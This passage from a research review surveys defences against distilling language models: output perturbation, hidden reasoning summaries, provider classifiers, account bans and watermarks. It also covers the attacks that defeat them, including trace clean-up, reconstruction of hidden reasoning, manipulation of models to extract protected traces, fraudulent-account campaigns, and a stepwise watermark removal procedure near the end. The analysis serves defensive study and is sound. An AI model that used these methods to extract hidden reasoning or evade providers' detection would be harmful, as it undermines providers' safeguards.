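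Allouah and colleagues looked at what the optimised version does to the text. According to the figures they quote from the paper, rewriting raised the target's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6% and lowered that of a Llama-3.2-3B substitute from 57.7% to 8.6%. But rewriting also cut the median length of the paper's 5,231 released traces from 240 words to 2. Most of the rewritten traces therefore contain no explanation that a customer could read or check, and the defence resembles returning only the final answer.

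The original tests used only the one-query-per-prompt attack that Libon and colleagues criticise, except that the rewriting paper also used a simple paraphrasing tool. In 2026, three groups tested antidistillation sampling against stronger attackers.

### Cleaning up, asking again and supplying the first word

Libon and colleagues kept the original models, training settings and 5,231 GSM8K problems. They focused on five defence strengths, with $\lambda$ between 0.0553 and 0.107, at which the target stayed at least 70% accurate. With one query per problem and no clean-up, a defence that lowered the target's accuracy by about 20 points reduced the substitute's accuracy by about 40%.

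The altered traces had obvious faults. One trace solved a problem about a man and his dog correctly, then printed "xD" over and over. Strange words also appeared at the start of traces and between paragraphs. Libon and colleagues wrote a short script that deletes repeated characters, lines and phrases. An attacker can run it without knowing anything about the defence. In the original attack, distillation had made the substitute worse at the stronger settings, but after the clean-up it improved the substitute at all five settings.

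They also tried more elaborate ways of cleaning the text. The best one combined the script with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, which marked noisy tokens for deletion. The substitute then lost only about one point of accuracy for each point the target lost. Deleting words to which the substitute assigned low probability made the results worse, perhaps because this also removes useful words.

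Next, they let the attacker resend problems that the target had answered wrongly. This made little difference when the total stayed at 5,231 queries, because each repeat took the place of a query on a new problem. With at least twice as many queries, the substitute recovered almost fully at the three weakest settings. At the stronger settings, it came close to full recovery when the attacker had as many attempts as an honest customer would need to get correct answers. The same extra attempts hardly improved a copy of the undefended target, so they were undoing the defence rather than improving the attack in general.

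Finally, they used a prefill to start every response with the word "First". This added about 5 more points, and with larger query budgets it brought the substitute close to full recovery at all five strengths. Fixing the first word concentrates the target's probabilities for the words that follow on fewer options, and the defence seldom changes a choice when one option is far more likely than the rest, as in the example of 0.98 and 0.02.

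A much stronger setting, $\lambda = 0.182$, resisted repeated queries, but few customers would want the impaired target, which solved only 67% of the problems within 16 attempts.

Resending wrong answers works only if the attacker can tell which ones are wrong. GSM8K comes with correct answers, but an attacker copying a model's legal advice or essay writing would have no correct answers to compare against. The clean-up script doesn't require them.

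### Choosing which traces to learn from

Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a game. The provider moves first and releases an altered version of the target, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, which has to stay close to the original. The attacker then decides how much weight to give each released trace, which produces an effective training distribution $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ that has to stay close to $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. With $v(x,y)$ as the training value of response $y$ to problem $x$, the two sides play for

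$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,].$$

For a given release, the attacker's best move is to multiply each trace's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the trace's value and $\eta$ sets how selective the attacker is. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a batch of two traces with values of 2 and −2, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. If the values are known, the provider's best move is the reverse, which is to multiply the probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda v}$.

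In the experiments, a trace's value is how much one training step on it would improve the substitute on a separate set of problems. Antidistillation sampling is designed to minimise this value, so the attacker uses the same measure to find the traces that the defence damaged least. The attacker can also compute the value on the real substitute, while the provider has to rely on a proxy.

This reweighting is the attack that undid most of antidistillation sampling's effect in the earlier example of a recovered share. Simply discarding every trace with long repetitions or characters from an unexpected writing system raised the standard substitute's accuracy by only 2.6 points, which left it 15.7 points behind the adaptive substitute. Libon and colleagues gained much more from a similar idea, probably because their program deletes the repetition and keeps the rest of the trace.

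The game also led Allouah and colleagues to a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts. They estimate a response's value by how much more likely the target is to write it than a proxy is, on the theory that such responses contain skills the substitute doesn't yet have. Putting that value into the provider's best move gives

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y)^{1-\gamma}\, q(y)^{\gamma},$$

where $q$ is the proxy's distribution and $\gamma$ is the strength. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the proxy gives them 0.3 and 0.7, a strength of 0.65 produces about 0.55 and 0.45. The target in effect writes more like a weaker model. DOGe does the opposite, pushing the target's words away from what small models would predict. The two defences rest on different ideas of what makes text hard to learn from, and no experiment has yet settled which is right.

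The table compares the two sampling defences, using the same target, proxy and substitute as Savani and colleagues.

| | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | Product-of-Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: target | 87.2% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K: standard substitute | 57.2% | 34.3% | 39.3% |
| GSM8K: adaptive substitute | 56.7% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| GSM8K: time to generate | 1× | 2.9× | 1.6× |
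| MATH: target | 61.8% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH: standard substitute | 15.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| MATH: adaptive substitute | 15.3% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| MATH: time to generate | 1× | 3.9× | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling looks clearly better than Product-of-Experts against the standard substitute on GSM8K. Product-of-Experts is slightly ahead against the adaptive substitute, though the 2-point difference is within the experiment's margin of error. It also runs faster, and its traces are easier to follow. But it is not a strong defence, because reweighting undoes about 60% of its effect on GSM8K, leaving a 7-point effect on the substitute, while the defence lowers the target's own score by nearly 6 points.

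Antidistillation sampling also needs careful adjustment. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a proxy half that size and kept the same $\lambda$, the target's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.052 to 0.027 restored it to 82%. A provider therefore can't assume a published setting is safe for different models.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

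The first two groups measured the substitute right after it had trained on the target's traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a serious attacker would then train it further with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. AI companies already use it to train reasoning models, often after distillation.

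Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes finds. Distillation increases the number of problems the model can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then helps it solve them more reliably. For Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 19.8% after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5% after distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Damaged traces may be good enough for distillation if they only have to provide a starting point for reinforcement learning.

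Javaheri and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. In the main experiment, the substitute, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter target. In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned from a 7-billion-parameter target at only the two weaker strengths. The table gives the substitutes' average accuracy on the three tests before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

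| Traces used | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low strength | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild strength | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High strength | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

For the Qwen model, reinforcement learning removed the gap at low and mild strength. At high strength, the substitute remained 6 points behind, but the target itself had lost most of its ability.

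This is weaker evidence against the defence than it seems. The Qwen model reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, and undefended traces raised that by only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost no gain to prevent. The results on Minerva Math, one of the three tests, are more informative because undefended traces added 2.5 points there after reinforcement learning. Traces altered at low or mild strength added almost as much.

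The Llama results, by contrast, suggest that the defence can survive reinforcement learning. After that training, substitutes trained on undefended traces still scored 3.6 points higher than the same model trained without traces, while those trained on altered traces scored lower than that model. At low defence strength, the gap between defended and undefended copies grew from 1.4 points to 5.6. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can work in some cases, but suggest that the target may simply have become a worse teacher. The attacker gets a worse copy either way, but if this explanation is right, the provider's customers also get a worse model.

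Reinforcement learning sometimes undoes antidistillation sampling, but the paper's title overstates the result for this defence. The attacker in these experiments trained on the altered traces without cleaning them up first. None of the three groups combined clean-up or reweighting with reinforcement learning, and the combination might well have closed the Llama gap.

### Changing the style instead of the words

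Later defences try to avoid the gibberish that reveals antidistillation sampling. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the few parts of a trace that most affect what a substitute learns, and adds the risk of detection to its version of the game. Libon and colleagues note that the paper's attacker tries to recognise the defence but not to break it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence must be judged by whether its traces remain fluent and usable, as well as by the target's accuracy.

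Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, keep the text mostly readable but make the target write in an unhelpful style. Their defence switches at random between four styles:

- Scratchpad, which is terse and informal
- Distractor, which begins with an irrelevant topic
- Dead-end, which tries a wrong method before the right one
- Jargon, which replaces plain words with obscure technical ones

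To produce a style, the provider collects 200 pairs of plain and styled responses to the same problems. It averages the difference between the target's internal activations on the two, which gives a direction $\hat v$ of length 1. While the target writes, the provider adds a little of that direction to the activation $x$ at chosen layers:

$$\tilde x = x + \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat v,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.1. This needs no proxy and slows the target very little. An instruction in the prompt to use plain English also failed to remove the Jargon style in the example they give, although the same instruction easily overrode a system prompt asking for jargon.

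The target was Gemma-3-12B. On GSM8K, the mixture of styles reduced the accuracy of three substitutes by between 9% and just over 11%. The strongest substitute, Qwen3-8B, lost only 6% to 7%. Distractor alone cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 32%, while Scratchpad reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy more than Dead-end did. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay then attacked their own defence. Rewriting the responses with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that rewords and reorders sentences, did not restore the substitutes' accuracy, but using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a more capable language model, did. They told Qwen to keep every fact and calculation, remove anything irrelevant and write plainly, without telling it which styles to expect. This worked especially well on the most disruptive styles, perhaps because those responses were longer and more detailed.

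The rewriter is slightly larger than the target, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could clean traces from a model much stronger than any available rewriter. But removing a digression is easier than solving the problem. In Libon and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter substitute itself rewrote traces from a 7-billion-parameter target well enough to weaken antidistillation sampling considerably.

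Stylistic corruption also depends on a monitor, because the provider applies it only to suspected thieves. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of the responses or fewer, substitute models did about as well as without the defence. They did markedly worse only when 75% of the responses were altered. An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts may therefore escape the effect even if the monitor catches several of the accounts. Customers flagged by mistake would get responses with added digressions and jargon.

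The same paper re-ran the two older defences with Gemma-3-12B as the target. Even at a cautious setting, antidistillation sampling left 19% of responses without a final answer, compared with 5% for DOGe and 1% for stylistic corruption. DOGe's responses often began well but then became repetitive. On a sample of 20 problems, they averaged 1,465 tokens, compared with 247 for the undefended model, and took more than five times as long to generate. A substitute trained on the unfiltered responses still reached 91% accuracy because it could learn from their intact beginnings.

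These results contradict DOGe's claim to protect a model without harming it, at least for this target. The designers of a competing defence ran the tests and chose the settings, so an independent test would be more convincing. No one has yet attacked DOGe or trace rewriting as thoroughly as antidistillation sampling.

### Beyond small models and school mathematics

The substitutes in these experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the defended targets between 1.5 and 12 billion. Almost all the tests used mathematics problems with a single checkable answer. A company trying to copy a leading commercial model would use a much larger substitute and would probably care more about programming or long, multi-step tasks.

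GSM8K is a poor test of how much a copier can gain from a strong target. Allouah and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It scored between 52% and 55%, no better than the 57% it reached with traces from the undefended 7-billion-parameter target. The small substitute seems to limit the score, so these experiments provide little evidence about copiers whose substitutes could learn more from a stronger model.

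Larger substitutes may resist the defences better. Qwen3-8B lost the least from stylistic corruption, and when Ngo and Chattopadhyay varied the share of altered responses, they found a bigger effect on the smaller of two substitutes. However, reinforcement learning closed the gap for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model but not for the larger Llama model. Two model families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

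Mathematics also makes some of the attacks easier. Resending wrong answers and reinforcement learning both need a way to check answers, and reweighting needs a separate set of solved problems. An attacker can check code by running it, but usually has no comparable way to check legal or medical advice. Deleting repetition and having another model rewrite the text need no answer key, so those two attacks are the most likely to work on other subjects.

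## How well do the defences on commercial language models hold?

The companies that sell the strongest language models rely more on withholding text than on altering it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a model's final answer and a summary of its reasoning, but hide the full trace. They also screen requests and check accounts. Outsiders know less about these measures than about academic defences, because most of the evidence comes from the companies.

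### The layers in use

A reasoning summary describes roughly how the model reached its answer and leaves out most of the reasoning trace, the text a thief would use to train a substitute model. The summary protects the model only if a thief can't turn it back into something as useful as the trace. Some APIs also send customers the full trace in an unreadable form, which they return with a later request, so the provider has to stop anyone from getting a model to reveal it.

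Providers screen for customers who are trying to do that or collecting training data in other ways. In February 2026, Anthropic described tools that look for accounts acting together and classifiers that search its traffic for signs of distillation, including requests meant to make Claude write out its reasoning. Like academic monitors, these methods rely on thieves behaving differently from other customers. But a provider can examine more than the queries, and Anthropic also used payment methods, internet addresses and the timing of requests.

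Account checks and bans are meant to limit how many queries a thief can make. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks protect a model only if a banned thief can't easily get another account.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues, who also tested antidistillation sampling, examined whether summaries prevent copying. They began with open models so that they could compare the results with copies trained on the full traces. The target was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the substitute was Llama-3.2-3B. One model summarised the target's solutions to about 8,000 mathematics problems, and another, no larger than the substitute, expanded each summary into a full solution. The rebuilt traces had to be as useful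 for training as the originals, but not identical to them.

The table shows the substitute's accuracy on three mathematics tests, before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The second round repeated both kinds of training on harder problems.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Full traces, before RL | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 19.8% |
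| Rebuilt traces, before RL | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Full traces, after RL | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% | 30.5% |
| Rebuilt traces, after RL | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 26.7% |
| Full traces, after second round | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% | 32.3% |
| Rebuilt traces, after second round | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% | 31.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the summaries seem to offer some protection, since the copy trained on rebuilt traces scored about 5 points lower on average than the copy trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two copies were nearly level on the harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH500. Training directly on the summaries was no better in the end than reinforcement learning alone. On Minerva Math, full traces added 6.3 points over reinforcement learning alone and rebuilt traces added 5.2, about 83% of the gain from full traces.

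On GSM8K, the easiest of the three tests, the substitute did worse with rebuilt traces than with no traces. Across all three tests, rebuilt traces provided only 39% of the gain from full traces. Javaheri and colleagues emphasise the harder tests because a thief would want help with problems that the substitute can't yet solve. This reason is sensible, but their conclusion depends on it. The second round closed the gap on GSM8K and opened gaps of about 2 points on the other two tests.

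The useful information came from the summaries. When the small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions gave no benefit after reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues then tried the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For comparison, they obtained the full hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models through a weakness that one of them, Alexander Panfilov, had already described with other researchers. More than 99% of these traces matched the length the provider had reported, so the reasoning of these two models was not reliably hidden either. Google had already fixed the weakness in Gemini. The team told all three companies about its results before publishing.

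After reinforcement learning, substitutes trained on the full traces averaged 28.8% for GPT-5 mini and 29.1% for Claude. Rebuilt traces gave similar results on the harder problems, but on GSM8K they did worse than full traces for GPT-5 mini and better for Claude. Small differences mean little, because changing only how the full traces were presented in training moved the averages by 2 to 3 points.

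The finding rests on one substitute model, Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen2.5 substitutes performed the same whether or not they had trained on traces, and two other small models were too weak for the test. Llama-3.2-3B learned slightly more from the open Qwen model than from Claude or GPT-5 mini, so it was probably too small to benefit from whatever the commercial models do better.

The problems were also easy for the commercial models. Half of Claude's hidden traces were 175 tokens (about 130 words) or shorter, and a summary of such a short text can't leave out much. A model working on a difficult programming task may reason for many pages. A summary would then omit far more, and a weak model might not be able to fill the gaps.

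The providers' own experiments suggest that exact traces do matter for harder work. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes Anthropic's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A substitute trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security, and that the advantage remained after some reinforcement learning.

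These results don't contradict Javaheri and colleagues, who also found that summaries are poor training material when used directly. Both companies compared full traces with summaries, but a capable thief would first rebuild the traces from the summaries. Testing rebuilt traces on long programming tasks, with a large substitute model, would show how much of the 8.6-point difference in Anthropic's test a thief could recover.

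### Could providers hide more?

Javaheri and colleagues argue that a defence applied to one answer at a time probably can't prevent distillation. If the visible text has the same content as the hidden trace, someone can rebuild an approximate trace from it. The provider could remove more of the content, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs its steps as much as a thief does, and the provider can't tell from a single request which of them is asking. They expect customers to prefer a less protected model to one that is harder to use.

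This argument is convincing for explanations that the customer has asked for, but weaker for the reasoning summary, which a provider could drop without changing the answer. Customers who want only the answer would lose nothing, but others would be worse off. O'Shei, a software blogger, objects even to the present restrictions, because users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. In long tasks, this may let them stop a model before it does something destructive.

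Dropping the summary would also protect some abilities better than others. In Jiang's tests, a substitute model trained on bare answers learned little mathematics, but it learned programming as well as one trained on full responses.

A provider can refuse a whole subject if it considers the risk high enough. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues cite the company's report that these stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity abilities. They consider refusal a reasonable trade-off for cybersecurity, but not for mathematics or ordinary programming. They also consider summaries useful even if copying continues, because summaries can keep passwords and other secrets in a hidden trace from reaching the customer.

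Defences that judge many related queries together are favoured for wider protection, but they are hard to run in real time when a thief spreads the queries over many accounts. Providers report that thieves do this.

### Campaigns that got past the defences

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which probably wouldn't look unusual for a business customer. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have had little effect on a thief who spread queries evenly.

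Much of the access came through commercial services that resell Claude. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before the company released the model it was training, but the campaign became the largest of the three. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

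The account checks therefore failed to keep the companies out, and the bans failed to stop them quickly. Detection worked better, but Anthropic identified the campaigns too late to prevent large-scale collection. Anthropic says that Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign, months before Javaheri and colleagues published their results.

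Other providers reported similar activity. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, and a memo to the US Congress in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of disguising its access to American models. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the White House alleged in an April 2026 memo that campaigns based in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

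The US government made its most detailed accusations in September 2026, when the FBI published an advisory together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. The agencies allege that Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had accused extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that distillation is the core of the six companies' AI development.

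The advisory also describes attackers who were already adapting to defences. Their software automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and they checked the quality of the answers they collected to detect countermeasures.

Even so, the agencies recommend improving detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Altering answers is a form of output perturbation, and a thief who checks quality may notice the altered answers and discard them. Like Ngo and Chattopadhyay's altered styles, the method would work only if the provider identified most of the thief's accounts.

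Some of the advisory's details may be unreliable. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. This discrepancy suggests the agencies did not check the lists carefully, though it doesn't disprove the wider allegation.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported a campaign aimed specifically at its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began in the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered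 no hard evidence for the link.

Outsiders can't check most of these attributions. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases because account details matched particular employees, but it also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Javaheri and colleagues note that allegations against DeepSeek in early 2025 drew rebuttals, including one in a paper by DeepSeek's own researchers, and that American companies renewed the allegations in 2026.

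It is even harder to tell how much the accused companies gained. The Interconnects commentary *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation vary widely between abilities. A company with no training process for some skill can improve very quickly by distilling a leading model. Much other distillation is more routine, such as using a model to clean up existing data. If this is right, the number of exchanges in a campaign is a poor measure of what it achieved.

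### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of these tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

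According to 许, the methods form three layers. The first limits what customers can do with the hidden reasoning. On some models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's earlier messages, and older models can't read reasoning from newer ones. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning and has a false positive rate below 0.1%. The third deters repeated attempts with tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

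OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes how the company combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The company now also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools, and its API drops hidden reasoning if someone edits the messages before it.

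An automatically generated news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), reports that in tests with six attacking models, the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Anthropic's new limits force some honest developers to update their software. At a false positive rate just under 0.1%, a provider would wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that developers may have to pay for these requests even though they get no answer. Still, blocking a single request does much less harm than closing an account, so a provider can tolerate more mistakes of this kind.

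许 reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. The company acknowledges that doing nothing would have been easier, because distillers are paying customers.

### Fewer tokens do not necessarily mean a worse copy

Anthropic's figure measures how much reasoning distillers collect, but a defence against copying has to be judged by how good the copy is. The two may be only loosely related. If a distiller was collecting a billion reasoning tokens, a 99% cut would leave ten million, which is more than the very roughly 1.5 million tokens of Claude traces in Javaheri and colleagues' experiment. A company training a large model for many kinds of work would need far more than the experiment used, so the cut may well hurt it. To find out how much, someone would have to train substitutes on the smaller and larger amounts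 of data and compare them, ideally after reinforcement learning.

The total also leaves out the summaries, final answers and code that customers still receive, which a thief can use for training or to rebuild approximate traces. The new measures mainly stop people from extracting the exact reasoning, so they do little against rebuilding. A distiller that switched from extraction to rebuilding would count as a success for the defence in Anthropic's figures. The company can presumably count only the distillers it has recognised, so the figures would also omit any campaign it missed.

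OpenAI's success rates are closer to a direct test of a defence, though they too measure extraction and not copying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about two attempts per trace at 54.0% and would need 500 at 0.2%. Combined with bans and usage limits, this would make large-scale extraction impractical. But an average can hide a few methods that work much more often than the rest. An attacker who found one would keep using it, so the average would understate the risk. Research on adversarial examples recommends reporting the most successful attack for this reason.

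Attackers have also had little time to respond. Anthropic published its results six weeks after the cut-off date for its new account rules and 18 days after it began charging for blocked requests. Some of the drop may disappear once distillers find new methods. Anthropic says its system has already blocked several new kinds of attack, which is encouraging, but its own engineers chose what to count and when to stop. Tests by an outside team with time to adapt its attacks would provide much stronger evidence.

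Even a lasting drop in copying at one company might not reduce the total. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection, and urges other developers and the platforms that resell access to adopt similar defences.

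## Do watermarks and fingerprints survive the theft?

OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a distillation campaign but offered no hard evidence. Watermarks and fingerprints are attempts to give a provider in that position a test it can run on the finished copy. Planting a watermark usually lowers the target's accuracy slightly, while a fingerprint doesn't affect accuracy because it uses a property the target already has.

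### The test behind a claim of ownership

Suppose the owner of a ten-class image classifier has 30 secret trigger inputs, photographs with a small white square in one corner, and has trained the target to label all of them "truck". The owner sends them to a suspect model. An innocent model might answer "truck" for 10% of them, the rate expected from guessing. With $n$ trigger inputs, a chance match rate of $q$ and $m$ matches, the p-value is the probability that an innocent model would match at least $m$ times:

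$$p = \sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

Nine matches out of 30 give a p-value of 0.002, so an innocent model would match at least that often in about one in 500 tests. Four matches give 0.35, which is no evidence of theft. A substitute is therefore suspicious even if it reproduces the watermark only 30% of the time.

An owner who checks 1,000 innocent models at a threshold of 0.002 should still expect to accuse two of them. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, set a stricter limit of one false accusation in 10,000 and estimate the number of trigger queries as

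$$N = \frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2}+Z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of false accusations, $\beta$ is the rate of missed copies, and the $Z$ values are the matching points on a bell curve. The success rate $d$ is the share of trigger inputs that produce the planted answer in the copy but not in unmarked models. With $\beta$ at 1%, a success rate of 10% requires 7,730 queries. A quarter as many should be enough, because the formula assumes each answer has a standard deviation of 1, and a yes-or-no result can't have one above 0.5.

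Because the formula squares the watermark's strength, a watermark that is ten times weaker takes 100 times as many queries to prove. A thief therefore doesn't have to erase the watermark, only weaken it until the test needs more queries than the suspect service will answer.

### Entangled watermarks and DAWN

Ordinary watermarks often disappear during extraction even if the thief doesn't know about them. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show why with a tiny classifier. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if their sum is more than 1. As a watermark, the owner also trains it to output 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. A thief who sends only normal inputs learns the rule about the sum, but the outputs contain no information about the watermark. In the example, the copy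 outputs 0 when the second number is −1.

Their remedy is to make the target recognise marked and ordinary inputs by the same internal features. The owner adds a trigger to images from one class, labels them as another class, and trains the target with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \kappa \sum_{l} \mathrm{SNNL}_l.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL) is high when marked images and ordinary images of the new class are mixed together in layer $l$, so subtracting it rewards mixing, with a strength set by the weight $\kappa$. A thief who copies how the target recognises trucks should then also copy its response to the white square.

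Jia and colleagues tested this against a thief who queried the target model with the images it was trained on. The table shows the watermark's success rate in the copies minus its rate in unmarked models.

| | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The defence lowered the target's accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The CIFAR-10 survival rate of 18.7% is uncertain, with a spread of about 12 points around it. On the same dataset, Xu and colleagues measured 39.9% survival, and Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, measured more than 99%. The studies used different targets and queries, so a single survival rate is weak evidence of how well the watermark would survive elsewhere.

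The DAWN watermark changes some of the target's answers but not the model itself. A secret key determines which wrong label replaces the right one. Slightly altered versions of an input get the same wrong label, so a thief can't expose it by comparing the answers. The owner records these inputs and their wrong labels to use in the ownership test.

### Weakening a watermark in a classifier

Attacks that recover clean answers from perturbed outputs also work on watermarks, since both defences rely on the thief training on the answers without altering them. Xu and colleagues tested several of these attacks with Knockoff Nets queries. The table shows success rates for DAWN, entangled watermarks, MEA-Defender (a later watermark whose triggers combine parts of ordinary images) and Xu and colleagues' own defence, Neural Honeytrace.

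| | DAWN | Entangled | MEA-Defender | Neural Honeytrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: answers as received | 49.1% | 39.9% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10: labels only | 49.4% | 8.9% | 40.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10: averaging over altered photographs | 6.5% | 2.1% | 15.6% | 68.8% |
| CUB-200: answers as received | 45.5% | 50.4% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| CUB-200: labels only | 48.4% | 34.8% | 97.6% | 46.4% |
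| CUB-200: averaging over altered photographs | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 34.2% |

Averaging did the most damage to the three older watermarks. It lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by at most 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 5 points on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. The test also favoured DAWN, because it assumed that half of all queries to the service came from the thief.

Xu and colleagues argue that hard labels can't carry a watermark because naming the class uses up all the information a label can hold, but a wrong label can carry one too. Their own results also don't fit the argument well. DAWN did equally well with labels only, and MEA-Defender did much better with labels only on CUB-200.

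A thief can also remove a watermark after training the copy. The Watermark Removal Attack (WRK), by Xiao and colleagues, uses the fact that most of these watermarks take an ordinary image, add a trigger and assign a new label. A decision boundary must therefore run between the original image and the marked one. The thief doesn't know the trigger, but can disturb that boundary in the following way:

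1. Take a small set of labelled images, 5% of the data in the CIFAR-10 tests.
2. Alter some of them strongly with adversarial noise and give these random labels.
3. Reset the model's last layer, then retrain the model on the clean and altered images, with a penalty that pushes the last layer away from its old weights.

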